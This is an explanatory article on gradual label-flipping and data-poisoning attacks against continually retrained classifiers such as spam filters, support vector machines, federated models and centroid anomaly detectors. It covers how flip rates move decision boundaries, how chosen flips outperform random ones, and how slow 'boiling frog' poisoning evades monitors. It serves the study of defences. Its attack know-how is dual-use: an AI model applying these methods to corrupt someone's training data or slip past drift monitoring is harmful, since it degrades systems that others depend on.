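# Gradual label-flipping attacks on classifiers that keep learning

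## What counts as a gradual label-flipping attack

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or normal and hostile network traffic. Many classifiers keep learning after deployment because the things they sort keep changing. A gradual label-flipping attack exploits this continued learning. The attacker feeds the classifier many small corruptions over many rounds of training, none of them alarming on its own, until it regularly mistakes one class for another.

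### A spam filter that learns every week

A company might train a spam filter on old messages. Each of these training samples has a label, "spam" or "legitimate", which is the class a person or program assigned to it. A learning algorithm uses the samples to find which features of a message (words, senders, links) go with which label. The trained filter divides all possible messages into two regions, and the decision boundary is where its classification changes from one class to the other. A message deep inside the spam region can change a good deal and still be classified as spam, while one close to the boundary may cross it after a change of only a few words.

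Spammers change their wording and customers change their habits, so the company retrains the filter every Monday. Suppose it uses only the mail from the last four weeks, which is called the training window. Other systems adjust the existing model a little whenever new data arrive. *Curie* (2016), a paper on protecting one common type of classifier, described both periodic retraining and incremental updating. It explained that they are used because security data shift over time, as when the walking pattern of a biometric system's valid user changes. It also noted that retraining opens an attack surface, since the new data come from an environment where adversaries are active.

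Data poisoning exploits that opening by changing or adding training data so that the trained model errs as the attacker wishes. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated a poisoning attack, though not a gradual one, on SpamBayes, a popular free spam filter. They assumed an organisation that retrained the filter periodically, for instance weekly, on everyone's mail, and an attacker who could only send messages. The attacker's messages contained a whole dictionary of ordinary words. They were correctly labelled as spam, so the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. About 100 such messages among 10,000 were enough to make the filter useless to most users. The messages were so long that, at 2 per cent of the mail, they contained six to seven times as many words as the original data.

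### The three conditions

A gradual label-flipping attack meets three conditions:

1. Someone who wants the model to err can influence the data on which it trains.
2. The changes reach the model over several updates.
3. The outcome is a systematic error in one direction: samples of a source class regularly come out as a target class.

Suppose a spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate mail. Spam is the source class and legitimate mail is the target class. The company takes its labels from customers, who mark messages as spam or legitimate, and the spammer controls some of the customer accounts. Of the 10,000 messages that enter the training data in a week, 5,000 are spam, and the spammer marks 50 of these as legitimate. The flip rate, the fraction of source-class training samples that carry the target-class label, is 1 per cent. The attacker share, the fraction of all incoming training data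 that the attacker controls, is 0.5 per cent, because the total includes legitimate mail.

In the next three weeks the spammer flips the labels on 100, then 150, then 200 messages. By the fourth retraining, 500 of the 20,000 spam messages in the training window carry the wrong label, a flip rate of 2.5 per cent, although the weekly number of flips never rose by more than 50. Whether this moves the boundary noticeably depends on the learning algorithm and on which messages the spammer picked.

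### Three ways in

The spammer with the customer accounts flips labels in the strict sense, replacing a sample's correct label and leaving the sample itself unchanged. An attacker can choose the samples randomly or strategically, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes strategic choice as the stronger attack. Random flips can also do serious harm. *PACOL* (2023) used them against models that learn tasks one after another. The attacker flipped labels only in the data for later tasks and left the targeted task's data clean, yet the attack was still strong.

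In a second form of the attack, the attacker changes the samples instead of the labels. To get spam accepted, an attacker could send messages that an honest reader would still call legitimate, making each batch a little closer to the spam the attacker eventually means to send. A reviewer who checks the labels would find nothing wrong. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a related one-off attack on images. The attacker slightly alters training images of one class so that they still look like that class to a person, but the model's internal representation of them moves toward that of a chosen image from another class. If the attack works, the trained model misclassifies the chosen image.

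In the third form, the model itself supplies the wrong label. This can happen with self-labelling, where the owner retrains a model on the labels it assigned to new samples, which saves the cost of human labellers. If a hostile sample lands just on the harmless side of the boundary, the model labels it harmless and is retrained on that label. The boundary shifts a little, so the next sample can lie a little further out. *BEBP* (2018) called its version "chronic poisoning" and aimed it at intrusion detection systems, which separate normal from abnormal network traffic. In each round, the attacker added samples near the current boundary that the system classified as normal. Retraining moved the boundary toward the centre of the abnormal data, and after several rounds the system was significantly worse at detecting abnormal traffic. This attack belongs to the second form as much as to the third,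 because the attacker chose where the samples lay and the system labelled them.

Only the first form literally flips labels. The name covers the other two because they also result in training samples that teach the model to answer "target" when the right answer is "source".

### Neighbouring problems

Random label noise is the least harmful of the problems that resemble a gradual label-flipping attack. Tired clerks mark some spam as legitimate and some legitimate mail as spam. If they do both about equally often, their mistakes mostly blur the classifier's boundary without pushing it to one side. The word "random" can mislead because researchers also use "random label flipping" for attacks in which the attacker picks the samples at random. If the attacker only relabels spam as legitimate, the errors have a direction no matter how the messages were picked.

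One-off flipping can produce the same systematic error with the same number of wrong labels, but they all arrive in one update. Anyone who compares the filter before and after that update can find a single large jump.

An evasion attack does not change the model. The attacker disguises a message when it is classified, for instance by misspelling the words that give it away, and the filter still works as before against undisguised messages. Nelson and colleagues call attacks that influence the training data "causative" and attacks that only send crafted messages to the finished filter "exploratory". A successful poisoner no longer needs a disguise. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) notes that poisoning does not require control over the inputs that the model receives in use. The distinction is less firm where a filter labels its own training data,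 because a disguised message that gets through later becomes a training sample.

A backdoor is an error that the attacker plants during training and sets off later with a trigger, such as a faint pattern laid over an image. Without the trigger, the model answers correctly. Goldblum and colleagues class backdoors as attacks on both training and testing because the attacker acts at both stages.

Concept drift is a change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and correct labels. It can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a new product brings new vocabulary into legitimate mail, and the filter has to adapt to keep classifying that mail correctly. Adversarial drift is drift that an attacker causes on purpose, and a gradual label-flipping attack is one way of causing it. Such an attack is hard to distinguish from ordinary drift because the company retrains its filter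 precisely so that it will follow slow changes in the data.

### Four hard cases

An honest employee who labels mail for years may grow more lenient and eventually mark as legitimate the aggressive marketing they once marked as spam. The wrong labels are spread over many updates and err in one direction, as in a gradual label-flipping attack, but this is not an attack because nobody wants the filter to err. The filter still ends up in the same state as if a spammer had bribed the employee. In practice, a defence that monitors the model's errors would catch both cases, but one that looks for suspicious accounts would miss the honest employee.

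**Customers whose behaviour really changes.** Suppose customers come to welcome newsletters they used to report. The labels shift from spam to legitimate week by week, as in the spammer's scheme, but the new labels are correct and the boundary ought to move. The third condition fails because there is no error, but this is hard to establish. A company might keep a trusted reference set, meaning samples with verified labels that incoming data cannot alter, and find that the filter's classifications match those labels less each month. In this case, the reference set is out of date. Because the labels can shift in the same direction in an attack and in natural drift, methods for separating the two need other evidence.

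**One large batch of flips, split into ten daily ones.** The second condition depends on the number of model updates, not the number of days. If the filter updates every day, ten daily batches make a gradual attack. If it retrains once a month, they probably all arrive in the same update, which makes them a one-off attack. The weekly filter receives them over two or three updates, but its training window is long enough to hold all ten batches at once. At the last retraining, the training set is the same as if the spammer had delivered everything in a day, and the resulting filter is the same except for any randomness in training. Splitting the batch changed only how much an inspector could have noticed on any one day. With incremental updating, the order and spacing of the flips can change the model itself.

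**A backdoor inserted slowly** meets the first two conditions but usually fails the third, because the classifier still labels ordinary samples of the source class correctly. This is true even if the attacker planted the backdoor by flipping labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) presented an attack that installs a backdoor through wrong labels alone. In one of its examples, the source class was trucks and the trigger was a wave pattern too faint to see without amplification. If such an attack were spread over many updates, it would be gradual and would flip labels, yet a test on ordinary pictures of trucks might reveal nothing. It seems better to treat such backdoors separately, because finding them takes different checks. The distinction weakens as the trigger becomes more common. If the trigger were a word that already occurs in a third of all spam, the backdoor would amount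 to a systematic error on a third of the source class.

### Why slowness should help the attacker

The idea that slow poisoning succeeds where fast poisoning fails is often called "boiling frog". Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues gave this name to strategies that increase the poisoning slowly over several weeks, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) explains its similar name with the popular story, rejected by modern biologists, of a frog that leaps out of hot water but stays in cold water as it is heated to boiling.

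The argument behind the name rests on four premises:

1. Outsiders can influence the training data.
2. Each change is small enough for the system to accept it.
3. Accepted changes add up.
4. No check compares the model with an earlier state that its owners trust.

If all four conditions hold, an attacker with enough time can move the boundary much further than any single accepted change would. But any of them may be false for a given system.

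The first condition holds widely. Goldblum and colleagues note that developers collect data from anonymous sources on the web, take samples directly from users, or train across devices whose owners control both the data and the labels. The condition fails where a company's own staff label data from sources that outsiders can't write to. It can also hold in part. The attackers Nelson and colleagues studied could write the body of a message but not its header, and the filter always learned their messages as spam. They could still get legitimate mail blocked. The researchers noted that attack messages labeled "legitimate" might enable more powerful attacks, which put spam into the inbox.

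As for the second premise, a system can test how a sample affects it before accepting that sample. The same researchers trained their filter with and without each message and rejected the messages that clearly did harm. In a small preliminary experiment, this caught every dictionary-attack message and rejected no legitimate ones. It could not identify messages aimed at one particular future email, because their harm did not show up on the mail available for testing. A slow attacker's samples are probably more like these targeted messages, since each does almost no harm by itself. But Chan-Tin and colleagues observed in their network experiments that an attacker who changes too little at each step achieves nothing.

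Accepted changes also do not always accumulate. Honest data arrive every week and pull the boundary back, and the training window discards old flips. If the spammer in the example stops after the fourth week, no wrong label is left in the window after the eighth. For a detector that accepts whatever lies within a certain radius of a centre, researchers can measure the accumulated change as displacement, which is how far the centre has moved toward the attacker's goal, counted in radii. Some detectors may be hard to shift. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) attacked detectors that learn to reproduce normal sensor readings and raise an alarm when the reproduction is poor. It retrained them after every poisoning step, adding the new poison to the old data, and found them comparatively robust.

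The fourth premise depends most directly on what the owner chooses to do. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) acknowledges that a monitor could stop the training once it detected a gradual decline in accuracy, and presents an attack that keeps accuracy within a reasonable range until its final step. Even when an attack doesn't hide the decline, detection depends heavily on which earlier performance the monitor uses for comparison. Suppose the share of spam the filter lets through rises by half a percentage point a week, and the company has set an alarm for any rise of more than two points. The alarm never goes off if it compares each week with the last, but it goes off in the fifth week if it compares each week with the filter's verified performance before the attack.

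## How flipped labels move a decision boundary

By the fourth retraining, the spammer in the example had relabelled 2.5 per cent of the spam in the training window. We can calculate the exact effect on an idealised filter if we assume that the spammer picks the messages to relabel at random, that training data are plentiful, and that the learning algorithm finds the rule that makes the fewest errors on the labels it receives. Real attackers and algorithms depart from these assumptions, but the idealised case explains much of what happens in experiments.

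### How the threshold rises

The filter has to give the same answer to all messages that share every feature it uses. Suppose a fraction *p* of the messages in one such group really are spam. With correct labels, the rule with the fewest errors classifies the whole group as spam if *p* is above one half.

The spammer now relabels a fraction *b* of all spam as legitimate, where *b* is the flip rate. Only (1 − *b*)*p* of the group still carries the label "spam". The best rule for the altered labels therefore answers "spam" only if

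(1 − *b*)*p* > 1/2, which is the same as *p* > 1/(2(1 − *b*)).

At a flip rate of 10 per cent, more than 56 per cent of a group has to be spam before the filter classifies it as spam. At 40 per cent, the threshold is 83 per cent. At 50 per cent, it reaches 100 per cent, and the filter no longer classifies any message as spam.

*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves a version of this for any number of classes. After the flips, the apparent probability of a class is its true probability times (1 − the sum of all flip rates), plus the rate of flips into that class. In the spam example, no labels flip to "spam", so the formula reduces to (1 − *b*)*p*. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that flipping both classes at the same rate leaves the boundary where it was, provided the rate is below one half.

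### Two bell curves

To see how far the boundary moves, suppose the filter reduces each message to a single number. Spam, the source class, follows a bell curve centred at +1, and legitimate mail, the target class, follows one centred at −1. Both curves have a variance of 1, and the classes are equally common.

At any point *x*, the ratio of spam to legitimate mail is *e*^(2*x*). The threshold above requires this ratio to exceed 1/(1 − 2*b*), so the boundary is at *x* = ½ ln(1/(1 − 2*b*)). The source-class error is the area under the spam curve to the left of this boundary.

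| Flip rate | Position of the boundary | Source-class error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 16% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 19% |
| 30% | 0.46 | 29% |
| 40% | 0.80 | 42% |
| 45% | 1.15 | 56% |
| 50% | no boundary left | 100% |

The same increase in the flip rate does more damage when the rate is already high. Going from 0 to 10 per cent adds about 3 percentage points to the source-class error, going from 30 to 40 per cent adds about 13, and going from 40 to 45 per cent adds another 14. When the rate is close to 50 per cent, correct labels barely outnumber wrong ones for most kinds of spam, so a few more flips change the majority label for a wide range of messages.

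The spammer's flip rate of 2.5 per cent moves the boundary by less than 0.03 and raises the error from 15.9 to about 16.5 per cent. To get half of all spam through, the spammer would need a flip rate of 43 per cent, or roughly 8,600 of the 20,000 spam messages in the window. In this example, an attacker who flips labels at random gains little unless the flip rate is close to one half.

After random flips, a higher score still means that a message is more likely to be spam, and only the cut-off is in the wrong place. According to earlier theory summarised in *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), an algorithm can learn the best possible scoring of samples from flipped labels if the chance of a flip depends only on a sample's class, and the only difficulty is where to put the cut-off. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) makes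 the same point about neural networks and adds that the wrong labels make training less efficient. A company that knew the flip rate could correct the cut-off, but the spammer doesn't disclose it.

How far the boundary moves also depends on what the company's algorithm minimises. The calculation assumed that it minimises the total number of errors. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) points out that a classifier that is optimal on contaminated data is generally not optimal on clean data. One notable exception is a classifier that minimises the average of the two classes' error rates, because the best rule by that measure is the same for both kinds of data. In the bell-curve example, the boundary would then stay at zero for any flip rate below 100 per cent, provided the attacker flips labels at random within the class.

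### Classes that hardly overlap

The bell curves above overlap a lot, so the filter gets 16 per cent of spam wrong even with no labels flipped. Many classifiers face an easier task. If the centres are at −3 and +3 instead, the source-class error starts at about 0.1 per cent. It rises to only 0.4 per cent at a flip rate of 45 per cent, and to 0.9 per cent at a flip rate of 49 per cent. At 50 per cent the filter stops recognising any spam, as it did with the closer centres.

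The better a classifier separates two classes, the less a moderate number of random flips affects it, because fewer messages are borderline. Where nearly every message in a group is spam, the correct label keeps its majority until the attacker has flipped almost half of them, so the classifier fails more abruptly when it does fail.

With many classes, an attack also needs far fewer flips if they all point at the same target. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) calculates that on a data set with 1,000 classes, accuracy would only drop off once more than 99.9 per cent of labels were wrong, provided the wrong labels were spread evenly over all classes. Until that point, no single wrong label is more common than the right one. An attacker who relabels the source class as one particular target class needs to flip only a little over half of that class's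 labels.

### Why the choice of samples matters

So far the attacker has picked samples at random. For an attacker who can choose, borderline samples are the worst ones to flip against at least one well-studied type of classifier. This may be surprising, because borderline flips are the easiest to pass off as honest mistakes, and labels near the boundary might seem to have the most influence on where it goes.

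During training, each sample pulls the boundary toward a position where its own label would be right. A borderline sample with a flipped label has little effect, since a small shift would make its label right and the algorithm incurs almost no penalty for ignoring it. Many algorithms penalise an error more heavily the further the sample lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so they will move the boundary a long way to reduce the error from a flipped sample deep inside the source region. Statisticians say that a sample has high leverage if its features are so far from the average that it has an outsized effect on the fit.

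An attacker can also choose flips that all pull the boundary the same way, whereas the pulls of randomly picked samples point in many directions and partly cancel. Chosen flips can therefore tilt the boundary as well as shift it. A tilted boundary ranks samples in the wrong order, so moving the cut-off back would no longer repair the filter.

### Support vector machines

Much of the early work on chosen flips concerned support vector machines, which were among the most popular classifiers at the time. Training a support vector machine means finding the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side, with a penalty for every sample that falls inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. The basic version has a straight boundary. The boundary can be curved if the machine uses a kernel, a function that compares samples as if they had many more features.

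In what they called a preliminary investigation, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data could subvert the learning process. They proposed a correction to the kernel to make the classifier more robust. The correction treats every label as equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020, *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*), but a deliberate attacker has no reason to flip labels at random.

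A year later, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert framed the search for the most damaging set of flips as an optimisation problem with two levels. On the outer level, the attacker chooses the flips, within a fixed budget, that maximise the trained classifier's error on test data. On the inner level, the defender trains the best classifier on the resulting labels. The levels are hard to separate because every flip may change the classifier, and how much each flip helps the attacker depends on all the others. So picking flips one at a time by their effect on the current classifier doesn't work well.

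Checking every combination of flipped labels is impractical even for small data sets. There are more than 7 × 10^30 ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and the researchers gave up on an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core workstation. They instead solved an easier problem, finding altered labels that the original classifier fits badly but the retrained one fits well, which took about three seconds for 300 samples. This method is not guaranteed to find the most harmful set, so the true worst case could be more harmful than anything they measured.

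They compared these optimised flips with three simpler strategies, which flipped labels at random, nearest the boundary first, or furthest from it first. In one test on artificial data, a support vector machine with a curved boundary had an error rate of 3.2 per cent. Flipping 20 of the 100 training labels raised the error to 4.0 per cent with random flips, 3.5 with the nearest, 26.5 with the furthest and 32.4 with the optimised set. In another test, the optimised flips turned a straight boundary by almost 90 degrees.

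They also ran all four strategies on ten real data sets and recorded the percentage of labels each had to flip before the classifier did no better than guessing. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across the ten data sets, for 300 training samples.

| Which labels were flipped | Straight boundary | Curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest the boundary first | 55–82% | 40–85% |
| At random | 37–48% | 12–47% |
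| Furthest from the boundary first | 17–43% | 7–33% |
| Optimised set | 17–43% | 4–23% |

Flipping the samples nearest the boundary took more flips than random flipping on every data set, whether the boundary was straight or curved. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to support vector machines' tolerance of errors close to the boundary. Optimising the choice of flips gave a clear advantage only when the boundary could curve. With a straight boundary, flipping the furthest samples first did about as well, and on four of the ten data sets it needed slightly fewer flips.

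The low figures for curved boundaries come from tiny training sets, so they need some caution. On the most fragile data set, the optimised attack had to flip 1.4 per cent of labels with 100 training samples but 3.9 per cent with 300, and the percentage also rose with training set size on most of the other data sets. A filter trained on 20,000 messages may be much more resistant. The same researchers also attacked the corrected classifier from 2011, which withstood random flips but was still badly degraded by optimised ones.

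In their joint paper, *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) assumed that the attacker had perfect knowledge of the system and all the training data, and that every flip had the same cost. They left attackers with limited knowledge to future work. Weerasinghe and colleagues accept the assumption as a worst case, arguing that a defender shouldn't rely on secrecy. That is reasonable for testing a defence, but it makes the percentages in the table a poor guide to what the spammer with a few customer accounts could do. The attacks also aimed to raise the overall error rate and flipped labels in both classes. Their mechanism is still relevant to turning one class into another, because leverage works the same way whichever direction the attacker pulls the boundary.

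### Choosing flips at every training step

The support vector machine attacks corrupted a fixed training set once. An attacker who can act during training has a simpler problem, because they do not need to predict the final classifier. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* studies this case for logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability.

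In its setting, several workers pass labelled samples to a central server. One hostile worker receives clean samples and can change only their labels. The attack budget consists of the share of all samples that this worker receives and the share of those that it may relabel. A worker who receives 10 per cent of the samples and may relabel 10 per cent of those can corrupt 1 per cent of the total.

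Each small training step adjusts the weights in the direction that would reduce the error on the current samples. Before each step, the attacker reads the current weights and picks the flips that will turn the step as far as possible from the direction it would take with the correct labels. In logistic regression, flipping a label changes the step by an amount that depends only on that sample's own features. The effects of several flips add up without interacting, so the attacker can rank the samples and flip the most harmful ones until it reaches its limit on flips. The paper proves that this is the best choice for any single step. Flips did interact in the fully retrained support vector machine, which is why picking them one by one worked badly there. It is still an open question whether a series of best single steps is also the best overall attack.

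On two-class image tasks, corrupting 0.1 per cent of the labels at every step reduced accuracy by around 6 per cent, and corrupting 25 per cent reduced it to the level of guessing. The 6 per cent drop is remarkably large compared with the bell-curve example, where randomly flipping 0.1 per cent of all labels, all of them in the source class, would raise the source-class error by about a twentieth of a percentage point. Besides choosing its samples differently, the attack on logistic regression never stopped, and the paper measured accuracy over the last 20 rounds of training, while the attack was still running. The results therefore don't show that a model would stay damaged once the flips ended.

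The researchers compared chosen and random flips more directly in tests with ten classes of handwritten digits and small photographs, using the same number of flips for each. The chosen flips generally did more harm, including to a small neural network, although the proof covers only logistic regression. For a fixed number of flips, the attacker did better by handling many samples and flipping a few than by handling few and flipping most, because a larger pool contains more samples with exactly the right features.

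All of this assumes an attacker who can read the entire model at every round. The paper suggests some situations where someone could change labels and nothing else, such as a compromised labelling tool or an insider at a data supplier. Reading the model as well is harder, though participants in some collaborative projects receive copies of it. The paper notes that an attacker without this access would probably do less damage. Its attack lowers accuracy in general. One version steers the model toward weights the attacker has chosen in advance, but the experiments did not test whether it could make the model mistake one particular class for another.

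### Circles and donuts

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) did test that, with a much less sophisticated attacker. The experiment used federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves and send a central server only their changes to the model. It started with an image model that sorted simple drawings into ten classes with 97.5 per cent accuracy. Ten simulated participants then continued training the model's final layer for 50 rounds, each with a private collection of drawings. The server averaged their results, giving more weight to participants with more drawings.

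Hostile participants relabelled every circle they had as a donut and otherwise followed the rules. At the end, the researchers measured how many of 500 untouched circles the shared model classified as donuts.

| Hostile participants | Their share of all training data | Share of circles relabelled | Circles classified as donuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
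| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

Five hostile participants with half of the data had no effect, whereas three with a third of the data did some damage because they happened to own most of the circles. The damage depended on the flip rate, and the attackers' share of the data was a poor guide to that rate. This agrees with the calculation for classes that hardly overlap, in which the correct label prevails as long as it has a clear majority. In the same experiment, a backdoor faced no such majority because no honest drawing contained the trigger. With the same five hostile participants, it worked on 31 per cent of the drawings that carried the trigger.

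The result at 64.3 per cent fits the calculation less well. Once most circles carry the wrong label, the idealised rule would call nearly all of them donuts, yet the model did so for only one in eight. This may be because the test circles were easier than the ones in the participants' collections. The researchers had given participants the drawings that the original model found hardest, and 403 of the 500 test circles had been used to train that model. They mention that this may have made the test circles harder to flip, but did not check. Short training is a less likely reason, because although the share of circles called donuts was still rising, it rose only from 11.8 to 12.6 per cent over the last ten rounds.

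Each configuration ran only once, so small differences mean little. But the gap between the two extremes is much too large to be an accident of a single run. There are no measurements between 21.4 and 64.3 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show at what point the attack starts to work.

Perifanis and Pavlidis designed the experiment for a summer school in Paris in October 2026, where participants were to draw on their own devices and some were to mislabel a class on purpose. The paper gives no measurements from that session. Perifanis and Pavlidis expect a single saboteur to have little effect as long as others draw the same class honestly. That depends on how many honest drawings there are, because with around five drawings per person, one saboteur could easily account for most of the circles. Perifanis and Pavlidis also expect a group that relabels most of the drawings of a class to flip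 it within a few rounds. That goes further than the simulation supports, since relabelling 64 per cent of the circles had not flipped the class after 50 rounds.

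## How small shifts add up when a model forgets old data

The flip-rate calculation gives the boundary's position for a given fraction of wrong labels, but not how far an attacker can push a model over many updates, each starting from where the last one ended. Researchers have calculated that distance exactly for one very simple learner, the centroid detector, which several intrusion detection systems have used.

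### A detector with one class

A centroid detector represents each observation, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space. Its centre is the mean of its training data. It accepts any new point within a fixed radius of the centre as normal and raises an alarm for anything further away. It then learns by including only the accepted points in the mean.

Unlike the spam filter, this detector learns only one class, "normal", and nobody flips a label. The attacker wants it to accept a foreign point, such as a request that would break into the server. That point lies outside the accepted region, so the attacker first sends points inside the region, on the side nearest the foreign point. The detector labels them normal and learns from them, which moves its centre toward the foreign point. If the foreign point starts three radii from the centre, the detector will accept it once the centre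 has moved two radii closer.

Most of the results come from Kloft and Laskov (2012), *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Their attacker can add data but can't change or delete any, and always knows where the centre is. The most effective point to add is at the edge of the accepted region, one radius ahead of the centre. An attacker who can't place a point exactly at that spot, or has to guess where the centre is, makes slower progress, so the limits below describe the worst case.

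### Why one batch is not enough

Suppose the detector has learned from 1,000 honest points and the attacker sends everything before a single retraining. Each attack point has to lie within one radius of the old centre, so the new centre, which is the mean of all the points, can't be a full radius away however many points the attacker sends. For example, 9,000 attack points move the centre by at most 0.9 radii. But after retraining, the accepted region moves with the centre, so the next batch can lie further out.

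In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) worked out how an attacker should divide a fixed number of points among several retrainings. The displacement, measured in radii, is less than the number of retrainings, so moving the centre by two radii takes at least three retrainings. An attacker with unlimited time needs the fewest points by adding one per retraining. Points sent early make the centre harder to move later, because they stay in the mean.

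### Remembering everything

Suppose now that the detector updates after every point and never discards any. With 1,000 honest points in the mean, the first attack point moves the centre by 1/1,001 of a radius, the next by 1/1,002, and so on. Adding up these shrinking steps gives a limit on the displacement *D* after *i* attack points, where *n* is the number of initial honest points:

*D* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*), which is the same as *i* ≥ *n*(*e*^*D* − 1).

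The number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance, with each further radius taking about 2.7 times as many as the one before. Barreno and colleagues credit the formula to Nelson's master's thesis of December 2005. Nelson and Joseph published an analysis of the same attack in 2006. The detector has since become a textbook example, and Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) begin their treatment of attacks on training data with it in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*.

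This detector also adapts slowly to legitimate changes in the data. Suppose the mean of normal traffic shifts by a small enough amount that the detector still accepts the traffic. A detector that has learned from 1,000 points needs 9,000 new ones to move nine-tenths of the way to the new mean, and one that has learned from 100,000 needs 900,000. Kloft and Laskov object that never forgetting old data defeats the purpose of continued learning.

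### Forgetting

The usual remedy is a training window of fixed size *n*. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the detector stores no individual points and simply moves its centre 1/*n* of the way toward each point it accepts. An attack point one radius ahead then always moves the centre by 1/*n* of a radius, and the thousandth has as much effect as the first. The displacement is

*D* = *i*/*n*,

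so the attacker's effort grows only linearly with distance. The table compares the number of attack points needed in the two cases, for 1,000 initial points and a window of 1,000.

| Displacement | All data remembered (at least) | Window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 200 | 180 |
| 1 | about 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 | about 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

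Forgetting costs the defender a great deal when the foreign point is far away and almost nothing when it is close.

If a detector drops one of its stored points at random for each new one, the displacement is still *i*/*n* on average. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, a technical report with the same title as the later article, treat dropping the oldest point as essentially equivalent. But dropping the oldest is worse for the defender, because at first each attack point replaces an honest one that lay, on average, at the old centre, and removing that point also pushes the centre forward. In a window of 1,000, the displacement reaches about 1.7 after 1,000 attack points and 2 after roughly 1,160. This is relevant to the spam filter, whose four-week window also discards the oldest data first.

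Dropping the stored point most similar to the new one can slow the attack, because the mean barely changes when the two points are close together. Kloft and Laskov tested this rule in a simulation with 100 stored points and 500 attack points, varying the number of dimensions from 2 to 100. The centre moved at a steady rate in every case. With few dimensions, the attack was about as slow as against a detector that keeps all its data. With many dimensions, it was faster than *i*/*n*, because even the nearest stored point is usually far away and replacing it still shifts the mean considerably.

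Kloft and Laskov suggest a larger window as a compromise. It slows the attack in proportion to the window's size, but it also slows the detector's response to legitimate change by the same factor, because malicious and legitimate points enter the mean in the same way.

### The pull of honest data

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. In most systems honest data keep arriving too, and they pull the centre back.

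Let *v* be the attacker share, and suppose the centre has come to rest at a displacement *D*. The attacker's points lie one radius ahead of it, at *D* + 1. The honest points lie on average at 0, where the centre was before the attack. The centre is the mean of the whole mixture, so

*D* = *v*(*D* + 1), which gives *D* = *v*/(1 − *v*).

Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected displacement does not exceed this value, however long the attack lasts. An attack point can lie at most one radius ahead of the centre, so it always pushes the centre by the same amount. An honest point pulls harder the further the centre has moved away from it, so the two effects eventually cancel.

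| Attacker share | Highest expected displacement |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 67% | 2 |

The attacker has to supply half of all incoming data to move the centre by one radius. Prolonging the attack also adds little. If the attacker supplies 5 per cent of the data and the window is 1,000, then after about 2,400 incoming points, only about 120 of them the attacker's, the centre has moved nine-tenths of its maximum distance. Continuing for another year would add at most the remaining tenth.

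The window size doesn't appear in the formula because it affects only how fast the centre approaches the ceiling. A detector that remembers everything has the same ceiling, but would need about 10,300 incoming points to get nine-tenths of the way there. Kloft and Laskov correctly describe the ceiling as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound for unlimited memory, but the improvement comes from the honest data, not from forgetting.

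The ceiling applies to the average displacement of the centre, but the actual displacement fluctuates with the random arrival of points. An attacker needs the detector to accept the foreign point only once, so a lucky fluctuation could be enough. For a share of 5 per cent and a window of 1,000, Kloft and Laskov's formula puts the standard deviation at no more than 0.024, almost half the ceiling. With a window of 100,000, this bound falls to 0.0024. They simulated the larger window for 500,000 steps, and the centre followed the predicted curve closely.

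### When the detector rejects honest points

The calculation above assumes that the detector learns from every honest point, including any that now lie outside the accepted region. A real detector would reject those points, which are the furthest behind the centre and would have pulled it back the most.

Suppose honest points are spread evenly along a line from one edge of the original region to the other. When the centre has moved by a tenth of a radius, the detector already rejects 5 per cent of them. An attacker with a 5 per cent share can now hold the centre about 0.11 radii from where it started, instead of 0.053. With a share above 20 per cent, nothing in this example limits how far the centre moves, because the detector rejects more honest data as the centre shifts, until it learns only from the attacker.

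Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit *a* on the false-alarm rate, meaning the fraction of honest points that the detector rejects. If the rate exceeds the limit, the detector returns to its original centre. In Kloft and Laskov's technical report, it also stops learning for a while. With this safeguard, the expected displacement is at most

(*v* + *a*(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − *a*)).

The formula describes the same balance of forces, with two adjustments in the attacker's favour. First, honest points pull back less, because only a fraction 1 − *a* of them is sure to count. Second, the missing honest points came from behind, so the remaining ones may lie slightly forward on average, which adds at most *a* to the push for each honest arrival. For an attacker share of 5 per cent and a false-alarm limit of 1 per cent, the ceiling rises from 0.053 to 0.063.

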